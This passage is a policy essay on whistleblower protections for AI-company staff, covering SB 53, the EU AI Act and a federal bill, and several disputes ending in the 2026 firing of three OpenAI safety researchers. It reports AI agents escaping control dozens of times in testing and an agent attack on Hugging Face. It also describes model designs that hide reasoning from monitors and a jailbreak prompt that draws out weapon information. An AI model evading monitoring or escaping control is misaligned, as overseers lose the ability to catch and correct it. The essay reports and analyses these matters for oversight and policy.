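Davis's theory is less convincing for people who had no part in the wrong. If a payroll clerk found a memo proving that a release would kill thousands, she surely ought to tell someone, but under Davis's theory she would have no duty to reveal it because her work didn't contribute to the wrong. De George explains her duty better, while Davis explains why the evaluator has a stronger reason to act than a clerk with the same information.

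Neither theory distinguishes enough between audiences. If the evaluator is mistaken, a confidential report to a regulator does limited damage, because officials can look into it and drop it, but a newspaper story can harm her colleagues and mislead the public for years. It would be reasonable to require much less evidence for a report to a regulator than for a newspaper story.

### Keeping secrets and spreading dangers

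The evaluator also promised to keep her employer's secrets. That promise matters beyond profit, because colleagues talk more openly about a model's faults if they don't expect to read their words in the press. But it can't require her to hide a grave danger from everyone who might prevent it.

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) regards leaking classified information as a kind of political vigilantism, but one that may be justified if the leaker acts with suitable constraint and reveals something the public ought to know. If that is right for state secrets, it should hold at least as well for a company's. Constraint here would mean telling as few people as possible, and only what they need to act.

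For the evaluator, this constraint also protects the public, since her best evidence is a prompt that gets dangerous information out of a model. Suppose the release would carry a 0.5% risk of an outbreak. Publishing the prompt would give her a 20% chance of stopping the release, but if the release went ahead, the risk would double to 1% because attackers could learn from the prompt. The overall chance of an outbreak would rise to 0.8%. If she had the same 20% chance of stopping the release without publishing the prompt, the overall chance would fall to 0.4%.

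Leaving out the prompt makes her warning harder to check, so she might be less likely to succeed. This is a strong reason to go first to an official who can receive the details in confidence. She could tell a journalist that the company released the model over an evaluator's written objection, but the prompt should stay out of the story.

Other leaks carry no such danger. Nobody could build a weapon with Meta's leaked chatbot rules, for example.

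### California: who may report what

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how the act builds on the state's general whistleblower law, which already protected employees who report lawbreaking.

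Any employee of these companies can therefore report a violation of SB 53, such as a late incident report, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's published framework. Only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law, meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, and damage following the theft of a model's weights.

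The evaluator qualifies. A security engineer who guards the weights probably does too, but a researcher who works on making models more capable may not, even though he could be the first to notice a problem. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the courts may have to settle who is covered. Contractors aren't covered, which is a serious gap because AI companies often use them to attack models in search of weaknesses. An earlier version of the bill covered them, and a California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the changes.

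A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe", not proof, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. But a risk is catastrophic only if it is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

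An outbreak that kills 10,000 people would clearly be large enough, and of the right kind, to qualify. It is unclear whether a 1-in-200 chance is "material", and the evaluator would have to risk her job on the answer. If she were instead worried about people directing the model to attack hospital computers, this part of the law would not protect her, because a human would be in charge of the attack. It also would not protect her if she expected only 49 deaths.

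The threshold would also have been a problem before the Hugging Face attack. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that an OpenAI employee who had seen that attack coming and warned the government would have had unclear protection. In California, she would have needed reasonable cause to expect something on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a person who notices strange network traffic can rarely say how bad things might get.

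### California: where to report, and what happens next

The evaluator may take her concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, also forbids developers from making contracts that prevent such reports. She doesn't have to try internal channels first, so the law lets her go outside the company sooner than De George would.

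Employees can easily send a warning to the wrong recipient. An employee reporting a violation can go to any government or law enforcement agency. But the list of recipients for dangers that break no law leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. Neither list includes journalists or independent researchers.

A large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company has to send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and its responses with the board every quarter. The monthly updates would help an evaluator at OpenAI, because OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for answering safety concerns.

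Under SB 53, an employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under that law when her manager punishes her.

If the company retaliates, she can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A successful plaintiff can recover her lawyers' fees under the California Legislature's final text. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking a proper set of remedies, which is a little harsh,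 since the law borrows several useful ones from the Labor Code. But the state's own penalty is weak, at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53.

The bigger weakness is that the warning may not reach anyone with clear authority to act on it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and no federal agency has established jurisdiction over these risks. The evaluator could do everything correctly and keep her job, and the company could still release the model on schedule.

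### The European Union

The EU's AI Act relies on the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to protect people who report breaches of the Act. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), this protection becomes enforceable in August 2026 for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer at OpenAI's Irish company could therefore use the protection, but a colleague in San Francisco couldn't, even if both work on a model that Europeans use.

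The Directive covers more people than SB 53. It protects employees, contractors, former staff, trainees and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. She can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. If the company then punishes her, it must prove that it had a legitimate reason unrelated to the report.

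The Directive is about breaches, and the evaluator may have one to report even though she thinks the release is lawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. If she has reasonable grounds to think the company has done too little about prompts like hers, she has grounds to think it has broken this rule. The Directive also counts conduct that defeats a law's purpose as a breach, even when it isn't strictly illegal. A danger that breaks no law in California may therefore be a reportable breach in Europe, though she would still have to persuade a court that she had reasonable grounds.

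The Directive also gives more protection to people who go to the press. A person may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they haven't acted in time, usually within three months. She may do so immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with it. The evaluator could argue that an outbreak would be irreversible and the release is only a week away. But it would be hard to call the danger "imminent" when she thinks the chance of an outbreak is only 0.5%.

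She can report confidentially through the online tool of the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The tool accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who she is. Someone in California could use it too, but she should be careful, because the AI Office isn't on SB 53's list of recipients and using the tool doesn't bring her under the Directive.

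Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have made a wider promise not to retaliate against anyone who, through work for the company, learns of systemic risks from its models and reports them to the competent authorities on reasonable grounds. On its face, this covers contractors and dangers that break no law. But the code is voluntary, and the people the promise is meant to help may not be able to sue if a company breaks it.

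### Other states and Congress

General whistleblower laws in two American states protect some AI employees better than California does. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's law covers contractors and protects people who report a significant danger to even one person. The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and appears to contain no whistleblower protection of its own, but the state's general law will protect people who report violations of the RAISE Act.

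Illinois's general whistleblower law protects employees who believe in good faith that an activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" (quoted in Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). An employee in Illinois therefore has some protection whatever SB 315, the state's separate AI measure, adds. Sayidali and colleagues, however, describe New York as the exception among the states in protecting reports of dangers that break no law.

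The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend similar protection nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees who disclose violations of law or a failure to respond to substantial dangers from AI, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026) adds that it would cover independent contractors. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration.

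The bill has had plenty of support but has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, reports that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate failed to bring its version of the defence bill to the floor in a 50–46 vote, according to the government watchdog POGO (2026), so the amendment's best route is probably now the negotiations with the House. Those talks were still going on in November (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

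Grassley also tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That change may not hurt the bill, which has sponsors in both parties, but President Trump would still have to sign it or let it become law without his signature.

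### One warning in three places

The evaluator's protection depends heavily on where she works, what kind of contract she has and whom she tells. The last column of this table describes a state that, like most, protects only reports of lawbreaking.

| What happens | California | European Union | A state that protects only reports of lawbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| She warns the authorities about the release | Protected if a 1-in-200 chance is "material" and she has reasonable cause | Protected if she has reasonable grounds to think the company breached the AI Act | Not protected |
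| A contractor gives the same warning | Not protected | Same as for an employee | Not protected |
| An engineer with no safety duties gives the same warning | Probably not protected unless he reports a violation | Same as for the evaluator | Not protected |
| She tells a journalist | Not protected | Protected in an emergency, or if the authorities fail to act | Not protected |
| She privately tells an independent researcher | Not protected | Probably not protected | Not protected |
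| She reports that the company lied to the state about the danger | Protected | Protected if the lie breaches the AI Act | Probably protected |

Unfortunately, the law does not protect disclosure to independent researchers. If an evaluator finds evidence of a biosecurity risk, an official may not understand it and a journalist almost certainly won't, but an independent biosecurity expert could tell her within a day whether her concern is justified. A law could protect confidential disclosure to a short list of approved experts. If one of them convinced her that the danger was small, she might never need to report it.

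In a state that doesn't protect employees who report dangers that are legal, her best hope is to find a law that the company may have broken. For example, if it told investors that its safeguards had no known weaknesses, she could report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission. But this is a poor way to warn people about a possible epidemic, because an official who investigates securities fraud might reasonably ignore the biological danger.

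### Should the protection be wider?

Companies worry about trade secrets because a useful report about a model's weaknesses may explain how the company trained it, and a rival would pay well for that information. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't protect the evaluator, who suspects no violation.

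Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline or office for AI reports, with set procedures for handling them. This would reassure companies that their secrets won't reach competitors, and reassure whistleblowers that somebody will read their reports. It also addresses much of the concern about hazardous information, because an evaluator who can send a dangerous prompt somewhere safe has less reason to give it to a newspaper.

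But an office that collects the worst weaknesses of every leading model would be a very attractive target for hackers. To reduce that risk, the evaluator could tell officials only that the evidence exists and where the company keeps it, and an inspector could examine it there. That would require a power to inspect, which California's attorney general doesn't clearly have when the danger breaks no law.

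Another objection is that people will abuse the protection. An employee who expects to lose his job could report an imaginary danger and then claim that his dismissal was retaliation. Requiring reasonable cause for the report should defeat the crudest attempts, and a company with good records of his poor work can still dismiss him. But proving its case may be expensive, and some companies will keep a bad employee to avoid the trouble. These are real drawbacks, but Congress has long accepted them for federal employees, who Sayidali and colleagues point out have been protected for decades when they report a "substantial and specific danger."

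Bullock and Arnold also warn against a narrower law that would protect warnings about dangers only when a company has violated its own policies. Companies could then reduce the number of protected reports by promising less. SB 53 has a mild version of this problem, because a company's framework determines part of what its ordinary employees can report as a violation.

Honest mistakes will be far more common than malicious reports. If 200 evaluators each correctly reported a 1-in-200 chance of an outbreak that would kill 10,000 people, then on average one outbreak would happen if officials did nothing, and the other 199 reports would come to nothing. Spending a week on each report would be worth it to prevent that outbreak, provided the officials could recognise a serious danger and had the power to delay a release.

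## What has happened to AI company staff who spoke out?

When an AI company and one of its researchers part on bad terms, the company often says the researcher broke a rule, usually one about confidential information, and the researcher says the rule was an excuse. Outsiders can rarely check either story. None of the best-known disputes has led to a court judgment about why the person left.

### Timnit Gebru and Google, 2020

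Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they pick up from text on the internet. Google told her to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected, and offered to agree a leaving date if Google refused them. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said that she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her.

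Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had reached reviewers too late. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter. Google's chief executive apologised for the doubts the episode had caused among staff, and the company later changed how it reviews research and handles sensitive departures. In February 2021 it also dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

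"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," which Gebru co-wrote, still passed peer review and appeared in March 2021. Researchers have been arguing about it since.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI, 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it wasn't clear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the safety team that Jan Leike co-led.

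He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In a podcast interview that June, he added that he had earlier sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that the company had told him the memo was one reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

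Anyone allowed to read the brainstorming document could probably judge within an hour whether it was harmless. Finding out whether the memo mattered would be much harder, because that depends on what his managers would have done if he had never written it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned the same month. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, and he said he had given up equity to be free to criticise the company.

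In May, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. They weren't allowed to reveal that the clause existed, and they could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign. Kokotajlo refused, and later put the value of his shares at about $1.7 million.

Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by a provision that let OpenAI take back vested equity. He said that he hadn't known about it and that the company had never taken back anyone's equity. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and had his signature on them. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but he could have found out what they said. OpenAI dropped the provision and released former staff from it.

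Kokotajlo's case had an unusually clear result because it concerned a written contract, which journalists could obtain and quote. But people who signed were not allowed to mention the promise they had made, so nobody knows how many signed and kept quiet.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees, nearly all from OpenAI, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

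1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise these concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let staff take their concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

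The last principle is the most demanding because the company would have to tolerate a breach of confidence. The signatories tried to limit this by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, if one existed.

California's SB 53 has since met some of these demands, but it doesn't protect staff who talk to independent organisations. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute largely about such conversations.

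### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers in October 2026

Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2025 they all contributed to a paper on "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a problem. They argued that AI companies should preserve people's ability to read this reasoning, since it can reveal what a model is planning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes what happened to them next.

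In the summer of 2026, people at several companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it on OpenAI's internal messaging system. He then worked on a similar proposal with colleagues, and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

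Korbak's job required him to talk to outsiders. OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, Korbak complained that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property.

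On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers' chats with him were set to delete automatically. About a week later, on 1 October according to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt and all three researchers deny leaking to The Information.

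### What each side says

Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders published a longer statement, which Financial Express reproduces. They alleged a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, and said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only while working with an outside evaluator.

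The day before the longer statement, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they acted "within the working norms of the time". They didn't believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. They feared the dismissals would make former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI not to use the firings as a pretext for dropping its plans to bring in outside assessors.

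By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he got no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.
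- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.
- **Wang** says OpenAI told her it was for opening an executive's email. She had needed access to the inbox for recruiting, and says she had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake, she says, and reported this immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what the problem was.

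Korbak's reply is a good answer to a complaint that he talked to METR, but not to one about what he said or which app he used. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal, though this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That may be true, but the deleted messages might have been the best evidence that he had done nothing wrong.

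The researchers also say in their letter that OpenAI was inventing its procedures during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, an employee could easily have broken a rule without knowing it existed, or followed one that a manager later remembered differently.

### What OpenAI hasn't disclosed

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, which written rule they broke or who decided to dismiss them. It also has not said whether it still suspects any of them of leaking to The Information. METR, which knows at least what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR.

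A company can have good reasons for this silence, since employees are entitled to some privacy and describing a leaked secret in detail would spread it further. But OpenAI could explain the charges to the researchers themselves without telling them anything they didn't already know. The researchers say they have never received a written explanation.

### What followed

Representative Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" on the day the news broke, when he can't have known much about the evidence. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a Fortune commentary published on 12 October, is also advocacy. Koch wrote it with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three help AI whistleblowers, and Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so they have an interest in the subject. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators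 and then reportedly fired people for doing so. This assumes that the firings were only for sharing information, but OpenAI says the misconduct was about more than that. They have a stronger argument against voluntary self-policing, which is that it lets a company share only what it wants to.

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. As members of the minority, they couldn't compel OpenAI to answer. Committees under Democratic control will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027.

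The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of it. The monitors' builders may have known what to look for, but the result still suggests that the two employees had found an important gap in monitoring.

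California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of them more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The suit is about the attack, and its introduction doesn't mention the dismissals. It could still bring out internal records showing who warned about monitoring and what happened to the warnings. There is no public sign that the three researchers have sued.

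Most of the evidence about how OpenAI's staff reacted comes from the people it dismissed. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Nobody has published a survey showing how common this fear is. His account is plausible whatever OpenAI's motives were, because even if the company was right to dismiss all three, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe.

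Balesni wasn't certain that OpenAI had a hidden motive. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation", mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

### The outside assessors arrive

The researchers' fear that OpenAI would abandon outside assessment has not come true. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will study bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

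This is less than Altman promised in September, when he said assessors would have access similar to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

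The rules for talking to staff matter most to anyone who wants to give a warning. Apollo's team may discuss company matters with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and can ask OpenAI to approve more people. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

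Korbak had asked for clear rules on how staff can talk to auditors, and these rules are fairly clear. They make an employee on the approved list less likely to lose her job for using the wrong channel, but an employee who isn't on it can't privately tell Apollo that her manager is hiding a test result. Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems better in this respect. Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which protects the secrets most worth stealing without requiring approval for each person who talks.

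By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's Alex Meinke complained that OpenAI wasn't giving assessors the access it had promised and had limited them to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks were continuing, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

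### The cases compared

| | What the employee disclosed, and to whom | Rule the company invoked | Did anyone examine the safety claim? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gebru, 2020** | A paper meant for publication, and criticism of Google in an email to colleagues | Internal review of research; Google said she had resigned | Yes, through peer review and later research | Google revised its procedures for reviewing research and for sensitive departures |
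| **Aschenbrenner, 2024** | By his account, a brainstorming document to three outsiders and a security memo to board members | Confidentiality | Not publicly | Nothing that OpenAI has announced |
| **Kokotajlo, 2024** | His loss of confidence in OpenAI, to the public | A non-disparagement clause, which he refused to sign | Not publicly, though journalists confirmed what he said about the contract | OpenAI dropped the clause and released former staff |
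| **Wang, Korbak and Balesni, 2026** | Disputed | Rules on sensitive information | Only in part so far | OpenAI brought in assessors, as it had already promised, with rules about talking to staff |

The clearest changes came when outsiders could read the document at the centre of the dispute, as Google's critics could with Gebru's paper and OpenAI's critics could with the exit contract. In disputes over leaks, the company can't easily publish the documents, and an employee who denies leaking would commit that breach if she published them in her own defence.

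The safety claim also gets less attention once the argument is about someone's conduct. The three researchers had asked whether people would still be able to read a model's reasoning, but within weeks the public was arguing about whether OpenAI could trust the researchers. OpenAI says it agrees that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable, but that doesn't show whether Astra is monitorable. Koch and his co-authors say that OpenAI's own documentation describes the model as harder to monitor. Apollo's assessment covers the related question of whether people could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to undermine its developers. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

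These cases can't show how often people lose their jobs for speaking out, because concerns settled quietly leave no public record, and there may be no record when a company pays someone to leave. OpenAI says its staff argue about safety every day, and most of them evidently keep their jobs.

### Breach or retaliation?

A fair leak investigation and an act of retaliation can look the same from outside, because in both a critic of the company loses her job soon after talking to someone she perhaps shouldn't have. Researchers who think their company is ignoring a danger are more likely than their colleagues to discuss it with outside experts, which makes them more likely both to annoy their managers and to reveal something confidential. Even a scrupulous investigator would therefore accuse many critics. A company that wants to get rid of a critic can also usually find a rule she has broken,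 because many people use unapproved apps or open an email they shouldn't.

Both explanations can be true. A researcher may have shared a real secret, and the company may have dismissed her for it when it would have forgiven a colleague who had not spoken out.

The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who did the same thing. Suppose 40 employees had discussed their work with outside researchers on Signal, ten of them were well-known internal critics, and the company dismissed three people, all critics. If criticism played no part, the chance of all three being critics would be about 1.2%. But that figure would be very weak evidence that criticism mattered if the critics had shared more sensitive material than the other 30. A reviewer would have to compare people who had sent similar material to similar recipients.

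The order of events would help too. If investigators began with everyone who knew the details of Astra's design and narrowed the list using access records, that would suggest they were looking for a leak. If they began with the people who had complained most about monitoring, that would suggest they were targeting critics. This test is harder to apply because investigators who honestly suspected Greenblatt would naturally start with his friends at OpenAI, who were mostly safety researchers.

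Balesni's claim that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt should be easier to check, because whoever gave him permission can say what it covered, and a reviewer could compare that with the text he sent.

OpenAI's board could settle much of this by hiring a lawyer who does no other work for the company and letting her read the investigation file. She could also interview Greenblatt and the three researchers and read any surviving messages. She would only need to publish whether each of them had shared confidential information, whether a rule in force at the time forbade it, and whether the company had dismissed other people for similar conduct. She could do this without revealing anything about how Astra works.
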